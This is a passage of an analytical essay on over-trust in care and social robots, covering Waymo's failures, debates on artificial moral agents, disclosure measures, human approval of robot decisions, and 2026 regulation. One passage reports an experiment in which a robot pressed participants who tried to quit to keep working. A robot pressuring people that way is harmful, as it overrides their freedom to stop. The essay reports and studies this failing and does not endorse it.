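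Robots can fail in these ways and still have a good overall record. Waymo claims a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. If that is right, replacing its taxis with human drivers would hurt more passengers and pedestrians, even though the human drivers would understand a police officer better. But the figure averages over all kinds of driving, so a city can't use it to judge how the cars behave at a fire or a roadblock. In December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic when a large power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights.

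### Which failures reach the record

These records depend heavily on who was watching. The federal inquiry into school buses began with a media report about one car in Atlanta. Austin could count violations because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. In a city without such cameras, the same fleet could break the rule just as often and have a clean record. The entry on the buses in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, consists of press articles, several about the same 19 violations. The number of articles is a poor measure of how common such failures are, because it mostly reflects how newsworthy Waymo is.

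Makers also supply much of the evidence about their own products. In its recall filing, Waymo explained the fault and reported that no collision resulted. False statements to a regulator carry legal risks, which gives some reason to believe Waymo's account. Miko's sales figure and 1X's video are not subject to a comparable check.

Some harms could not be detected today even with perfect observation. PIRG's staff think nobody will know how AI companions affect children's social development until the first generation that plays with them has grown up. By then the toys of 2026 will be long gone, and their effects will be hard to separate from other influences on the children.

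None of these cases shows harm resulting from a deployer giving a robot the kind of moral decision Sharkey has in mind, such as whether to restrain a child or override a patient. The closest is the taxi that prioritised clearing the way for a bus over waiting for the children, which its engineers thought of as traffic behaviour. The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that this never happens. Waymo has to report a crash to the regulator within days, but if a care home let a robot decide whether to pass on Helen's refusal, and the robot decided badly, the only sign might be that her notes didn't mention the refusal.

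## Measures against overestimation and whether they work

A bad moral decision by a care robot may leave no trace, so waiting for a record of harm could delay action too long. Sharkey wants people to act earlier and considers two responses. Engineers can try to build robots with some ethical ability, or people can keep robots out of roles that demand moral judgement.

She sees some value in building such robots, because programmers who try to write ethics into a machine have to spell out their assumptions, which improves our understanding of ethics even if no robot ever becomes a moral agent. But she thinks limiting robots' roles is more responsible, given the gap she sees between robots' moral ability and people's. People also remain responsible for what a robot does in a role they gave it. She doubts that testing would reveal a robot's limits, partly because developers care more about showing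 its strengths.

Sharkey's proposal requires a way to tell which roles demand moral judgement. In her account, a situation demands such judgement if it is ambiguous, has no single correct answer and depends on understanding the people in it. A cash machine that pays out the right amount and an autopilot that lands a plane make no moral decisions. A robot bartender does make them, because it has to decide whom to serve and what behaviour to accept.

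A manager can apply this test without knowing how a robot works, because it concerns only the job. But the case for excluding robots from those jobs depends on the current size of the gap, which has narrowed since 2017. Even so, the models in NormAct still broke most norms unless someone pointed them out.

### Whether to build artificial moral agents

The fullest case against building ethical robots comes from van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. By an artificial moral agent they mean a robot that reasons about moral questions, beyond safety and security, without a person's input at the time. They reject each of the reasons that supporters give for building one:

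- Supporters say that robots will inevitably enter hospitals and care homes and will need moral reasoning there. But a therapy dog works in a care home without reasoning about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises an operator who makes the decision. A machine can be in a moral situation without having a moral role.
- Supporters say that moral robots would do less harm. But manufacturers made lawnmowers safer by adding guards, and lift doors by adding sensors.
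- Supporters say that complex robots are too unpredictable for programmers to plan for every case. But nobody minds that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is unpredictable, because all it can do is play Go.
- Supporters say that moral robots would earn public trust. But it is inconsistent to expect a machine to be unpredictable and also expect people to trust it.
- Supporters say that a moral robot could refuse to let people misuse it. But if an older man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, it isn't clear whether fetching the wine would be misuse.

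Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that robots could reason better than people about ethics, because people don't agree on a standard of moral truth by which to judge the robots' reasoning. If robots did reason better, people who left moral decisions to them might lose the skill of making such decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and they ask supporters of these robots to give better reasons for them.

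In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster needs only to be safe, but they argue that safety isn't enough in three kinds of case: when doing nothing would allow harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with a different value such as autonomy. In these cases, a robot may need to make a moral judgement itself if asking a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Their main example is a driverless car that can't avoid a crash and has no time to consult anyone.

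Another of their examples is Helen's case, in which a patient refuses medicine. The robot has plenty of time to consult the nurse, but Helen has asked it not to tell anyone, so consulting the nurse would break her confidence. Keeping a person in charge doesn't spare the robot the moral choice here, because the choice is whether to involve that person.

The example of the glass of wine also counts against van Wynsberghe and Robbins. They use it to show that the right answer is unclear, but a robot without moral reasoning will still either fetch the wine or not. Somebody has to decide in advance which it will do, whether or not anyone calls the result a moral machine. The manager could avoid the problem by not giving the robot that job, which is Sharkey's second response.

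Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In a joint reply, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), including Alan Winfield, count robots that are only implicitly ethical as artificial moral agents. Moor illustrated this kind of machine with a cash machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would describe many of these as safe robots and not object to them.

Formosa and Ryan accept that caution is justified with children and vulnerable older people, but they reject a general ban and want people to judge each use by its context. In a care home, the two sides may therefore disagree less about what a robot should do now than about whether engineers should work towards letting it do more.

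### Appearance, voice and wording

Removing misleading cues can help people understand what a robot can do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recommends that designers avoid humanlike cues that a system does not need in order to work. Friendly speech may help someone use a ticket machine, but in a medical or educational setting it may lead people to rely on the machine too much.

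Experiments with chatbots suggest that individual cues have uneven effects. In one experiment in the review, replacing "the system" with "I" didn't make the chatbot seem more human overall. In another, expressions of empathy made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly labelled as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. Labelling the chatbot therefore didn't cancel the effect of the empathy. These experiments measured impressions of software, so we can't infer from them how often a nurse would leave a resident alone with a robot. In the drone experiment with the guessing robot, a more humanlike appearance increased trust only slightly.

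Designers could also keep a cue and make it informative. Suppose Helen's robot turns towards her every time she speaks. She can't tell from this whether it has understood her. If it instead turned 90 percent of the time when it had processed her words correctly and 10 percent of the time when it hadn't, the gesture would be useful evidence. The robot would have to detect its own failures, which is often the difficult part.

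### Reminders that the robot is a machine

Matthias Scheutz suggested in 2011 that the law should require a robot to keep reminding its user that it is only a machine and has no emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that these reminders would stop people from becoming attached to the robot. They also worry that the reminders would spoil the comfort some people get from a robot pet.

The review of anthropomorphism describes three less repetitive measures for chatbots, suggested by a researcher named Birch. Developers could give users a short introduction to what the system is, occasionally ask them to adjust its personality as a reminder that somebody designed it, or have it break character from time to time.

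The evidence mostly supports the Sharkeys' doubts about attachment. Berzuk and colleagues recount how Replika, a companion chatbot, lost the ability to have erotic conversations in 2023. Users were so upset that the company felt it had to post information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for existing users. Most users presumably knew that Replika was a chatbot. Two of the older people who met Pepper in the English retirement villages also became highly attached to it, although they regarded its show of emotion as a deception.

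These cases can't show that reminders have no effect, because nobody compared similar users with and without them. But reminding people that a robot is only a machine corrects a mistake they seldom make. The manager who removes a nurse from the night shift knows that the robot is a machine. She doesn't know how many falls it misses, and the reminder doesn't include that information.

### Stated limits and confidence

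A more useful disclosure would describe the robot's performance, such as "This robot reported 14 of the last 20 falls within five minutes." The manager could use this when planning the rota. The disclosure would also have to be in plain language. Berzuk and colleagues compare unclear disclosures with medical consent, where a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realise that the surgeon will remove a whole organ.

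A robot can also state how sure it is of a particular report. The review of anthropomorphism gives the example of a banner that recommends independent checking when confidence is low, but warns that a language model's own statement of confidence isn't a calibrated estimate. Confidence is calibrated if reports marked "90 percent sure" are right 90 percent of the time. If the robot says on 100 nights that it is 90 percent sure Helen is asleep, but is right on only 70 of them, a nurse who believes the figure will overestimate the robot's accuracy by 20 percentage points, even though the figure was meant to prevent overestimation.

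Accurate warnings may fail too if people get them at the wrong moment. When an experimenter told five participants in the Georgia Tech evacuation that the robot had broken down, all five still followed it. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share who would follow the robot despite the warning runs from about 48 to 100 percent, so the warning could deter up to about half of such people. In the drone experiment, participants often deferred to a robot that had described itself as fallible. Neither experiment included a matched group without the warning, so the warnings may have had some effect.

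Changing what people believe about a robot doesn't always change what they do. Aroyo and colleagues point out that errors normally lead people to adjust their trust in a machine and find ways to keep it under control, but the people who obeyed Maha Salem's erratic robot changed their opinion of it without changing their behavior.

In a study by Berzuk and colleagues, participants had to do menial tasks, and the experimenters told them they could quit at any time. Whenever someone tried to quit, a robot prodded them to continue, and nearly half obeyed. Many of them believed the robot was broken or mistaken. Some said they had obeyed because robots can't respond to anything unexpected, so for them a correct belief about the robot's limits was a reason to obey.

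The tasks were harmless, and people might have obeyed a human supervisor at least as often. Still, the experiment shows that information about a robot's limits isn't enough when the pressure comes from the situation. An easy way to refuse, such as a button that ends the session, might have helped more.

Information is therefore likely to work best for people who decide calmly and in advance. A manager can compare a success rate with the cost of hiring another nurse. A resident who hears an alarm at night probably can't use a percentage, so someone else has to make sure beforehand that the robot won't lead her the wrong way.

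### Training for users

Aroyo and colleagues call for education that helps people recognise when they trust a machine too much. Results so far suggest that teaching people how a machine works isn't enough. The review of anthropomorphism describes a curriculum on conversational AI that improved school students' understanding of several topics. In a related study, students who spent a week in workshops learning to program Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, afterwards rated it as more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they didn't see it as significantly less human.

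Someone who has just programmed Alexa to do something new has a reason to rate its abilities higher, so a higher rating may not be a failure. The study can't show whether the students had started to overestimate Alexa, because it measured their impressions and not their predictions of what it could do. Chen and colleagues' video about how language models work did improve viewers' behaviour slightly, by making them better at rejecting self-contradictory replies.

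A care home could train staff directly for their work with a robot by asking them to predict how it will act in twenty staged situations, letting them watch, and scoring their predictions. Each nurse would learn how wrong her expectations were. She would have to repeat the exercise after a major software update. The robot would also probably detect staged falls more easily than real ones.

### Human approval of important decisions

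Many proposals keep a person in charge of the final decision. The robot might recommend reporting a refused tablet, for example, and a nurse would approve or reject the recommendation. How much this helps depends on how many of the robot's mistakes she catches:

mistakes that get through = robot's error rate × (1 − share of mistakes she catches)

Suppose a robot is wrong in 10 percent of its recommendations and the nurse catches 60 percent of the mistakes. Of every 1,000 recommendations, 40 mistakes get through. The manufacturer then reduces the robot's error rate to 2 percent. If the nurse stays as careful as before, 8 mistakes will get through. But she now sees so few mistakes that she may start approving recommendations without reading them. If she catches only 10 percent, 18 get through. That is still better than 40, but a manager who assumed that the nurse would stay as careful would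 overestimate how reliable the robot and nurse are together.

People with the final say don't always use it well. The participants in the drone experiment and the remote worker who gave the Waymo car the wrong answer about the school bus all had the final say.

Approving recommendations may also weaken the skill needed to judge them. The review of anthropomorphism cites an experiment in which drivers who followed spoken and visual directions did worse on tests of orientation and route recognition than drivers who used paper maps. A nurse who has spent three years only approving recommendations may similarly find it harder to judge a refusal on her own, though it is not yet clear whether such losses last. Formosa and Ryan take the loss of moral skills seriously but see it as a reason to be careful about which tasks people hand over and how often.

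### Duties on makers and deployers

All these measures require something of the robot's users. Berzuk and colleagues think this is often unfair and compare makers of social robots with bars. The law gives bars a duty to protect their customers because they profit from selling alcohol, which weakens people's judgement. A company that uses a robot's charm to make people less cautious would have a similar duty.

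The principle against deceptive design from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funding body, also states that robots' "machine nature should be made transparent". Sharkey and Sharkey call this a step in the right direction but want more detail about what counts as deception and who is responsible for it. The principle has the same weakness as reminding users that a robot is a machine, because they can know this without knowing how often the robot fails.

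Sharkey and Sharkey's proposal to prohibit sensitive uses until there is convincing evidence of benefit would put the burden of proof on manufacturers and sellers. How much evidence this takes depends on the claim. Suppose a company claims that its robot detects at least 95 percent of falls. To support this with 95 percent confidence and no misses, it needs n falls such that:

0.95ⁿ < 0.05, so n ≥ 59

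A company can feasibly test whether its robot detects 59 falls in a row by trying it in several homes where staff also watch the residents. It would be much harder to show that a companion robot doesn't harm a child's development, because that would take years and require a comparison group.

The Sharkeys also suggest a quality mark for robots that pass a set of ethical checks. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics piloted such a mark based on eight principles: security, safety, privacy, fairness, sustainability, accountability, transparency and well-being. The Sharkeys think the scheme could be extended to cover deception.

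A certification mark could itself cause overestimation. A manager who sees it on the box may conclude that the robot can safely watch a corridor alone, when the assessors checked only that it stores data securely and doesn't crush fingers. The mark would be safer if it named the tasks and settings that the assessors had tested. It should also lapse when the manufacturer replaces the robot's language model, since the old tests no longer apply.

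Audits before deployment could supply some of the missing information. Existing audits for discrimination and cultural differences use written prompts, so a care home could run them cheaply before buying a robot. But they test the language model's choices, not whether the robot would notice Helen on the floor. Sharkey's remark about developers also suggests somebody other than the manufacturer should choose the tests.

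The Sharkeys also propose limits on how companies use people's trust in robots. Lawmakers could forbid robots that pose as friends from using people's data to influence what those people buy, require companies to be open about sharing what a robot records, and restrict advertising that exaggerates a robot's abilities. Sharkey would also stop using words like "ethical" to describe robots. For example, the Andersons' medicine robot would be called a patient reminder system.

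### Laws as of late 2026

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to disclose that a system is artificial. The table lists the main rules and whether they apply to physical robots.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach robots? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duty | Providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | Yes, but it adds little if the robot is obviously a machine |
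| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Testing, documentation and human oversight | Only for listed uses and certain regulated products |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety requirements for machines, from January 2027 | Yes |
| China's rules on human-like AI interaction | Duties on companies that offer such services | Possibly, if the robot provides such a service |
| New York's law on AI companions | A notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours during continued use | Possibly, if the robot acts as a companion |
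| California's law on companion chatbots | A notice if people could mistake the system for a human, and repeated notices for minors | Possibly, if the robot acts as a companion |

The review of anthropomorphism notes that the two state laws cover only particular kinds of interaction. New York and California have also passed laws about AI toys, which are physical products. China's rules took effect on July 15, 2026. Before then, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two companies were withdrawing such agents. This is evidence that the rules changed what companies offer, but not that users' beliefs became more accurate.

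The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems come closest to addressing overestimation. The Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. It also requires that the people who oversee the system can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law has postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A robot that only watches a care home corridor may never fall under them, because general supervision in a care home isn't among the listed high-risk uses.

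The Machinery Regulation could both reduce and increase overestimation. For some machines that act autonomously and change their own behaviour, it requires makers, where relevant, to have the machine communicate what it is going to do and why, which should help people predict it. The same provision also calls for the machine to respond appropriately to people, for example through words, gestures and facial expressions, which are among the cues that lead people to credit a robot with understanding.

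### A robot in charge of a classroom for an hour

Suppose a head teacher is short of staff and wants a language-model robot to supervise 25 nine-year-olds for an hour while they do exercises. The table lists what the job involves. It uses the names of two policies: "building" means giving robots some ethical ability and letting them do what they have been shown to do well, and "limiting" means keeping them out of roles that need moral judgement.

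| Task | Needs moral judgement? | Building | Limiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the register | No | Robot | Robot |
| Read out the exercise and answer questions about it | Rarely | Robot | Robot |
| Call an adult when the fire alarm sounds | No | Robot | Robot |
| Tell whether a child with scissors is making something or about to hurt someone | Yes | Robot, after tests | Adult |
| Decide whether a noisy child is misbehaving or upset | Yes | Robot, after tests | Adult |
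| Praise or punish a child | Yes | Robot for praise, after tests | Adult |
| Decide whether a child is ready for harder work | Yes | Robot suggests, teacher approves | Adult |
| Respond to a child who says she is afraid to go home | Yes | Adult, whom the robot calls | Adult |
| Physically restrain a child | Yes | Adult | Adult |

The head teacher might hope to give the robot only the first three tasks. But the other tasks don't come at scheduled times. If each child has a 2 percent chance of doing something during the hour that calls for moral judgement, the chance that at least one of them does is:

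1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

Limiting the robot's role therefore means not leaving it alone with the class, even though it may do several of the tasks. It could assist while an adult stays in the room. The school would get some help with the lesson, but the adult would still have to be there for the whole hour, much as the Japanese care home found that Pepper's exercise class still needed a care worker.

Under the policy of building ethical ability, the school could leave the robot unsupervised once it had passed suitable tests. At the assumed rate, one such event happens about every two hours of lessons. To show with 95 percent confidence that the robot handles at least 95 percent of such events well, the school would need to see it handle 59 without a mistake, which would take about 118 hour-long lessons with an adult watching. Teachers would also have to agree on what counts as handling an event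 well. Success in 59 ordinary disputes would still be very weak evidence of how the robot would respond to the child who is afraid to go home.

EU law would already restrict the design of a classroom robot. The AI Act bans systems that infer pupils' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The robot therefore couldn't scan the class for boredom, and its maker would have to show that any detection of distress was for safety. If the robot assessed pupils' learning or the level of work they should get, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would probably apply from December 2027.

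For now, both policies keep an adult in the room. They differ on whether the school should treat those supervised lessons as a trial that could one day let the adult leave. The decision would be harder if the class would otherwise have nobody in charge. In that case, a robot that can only call an adult might make the children safer, provided that the head teacher keeps looking for a supply teacher.
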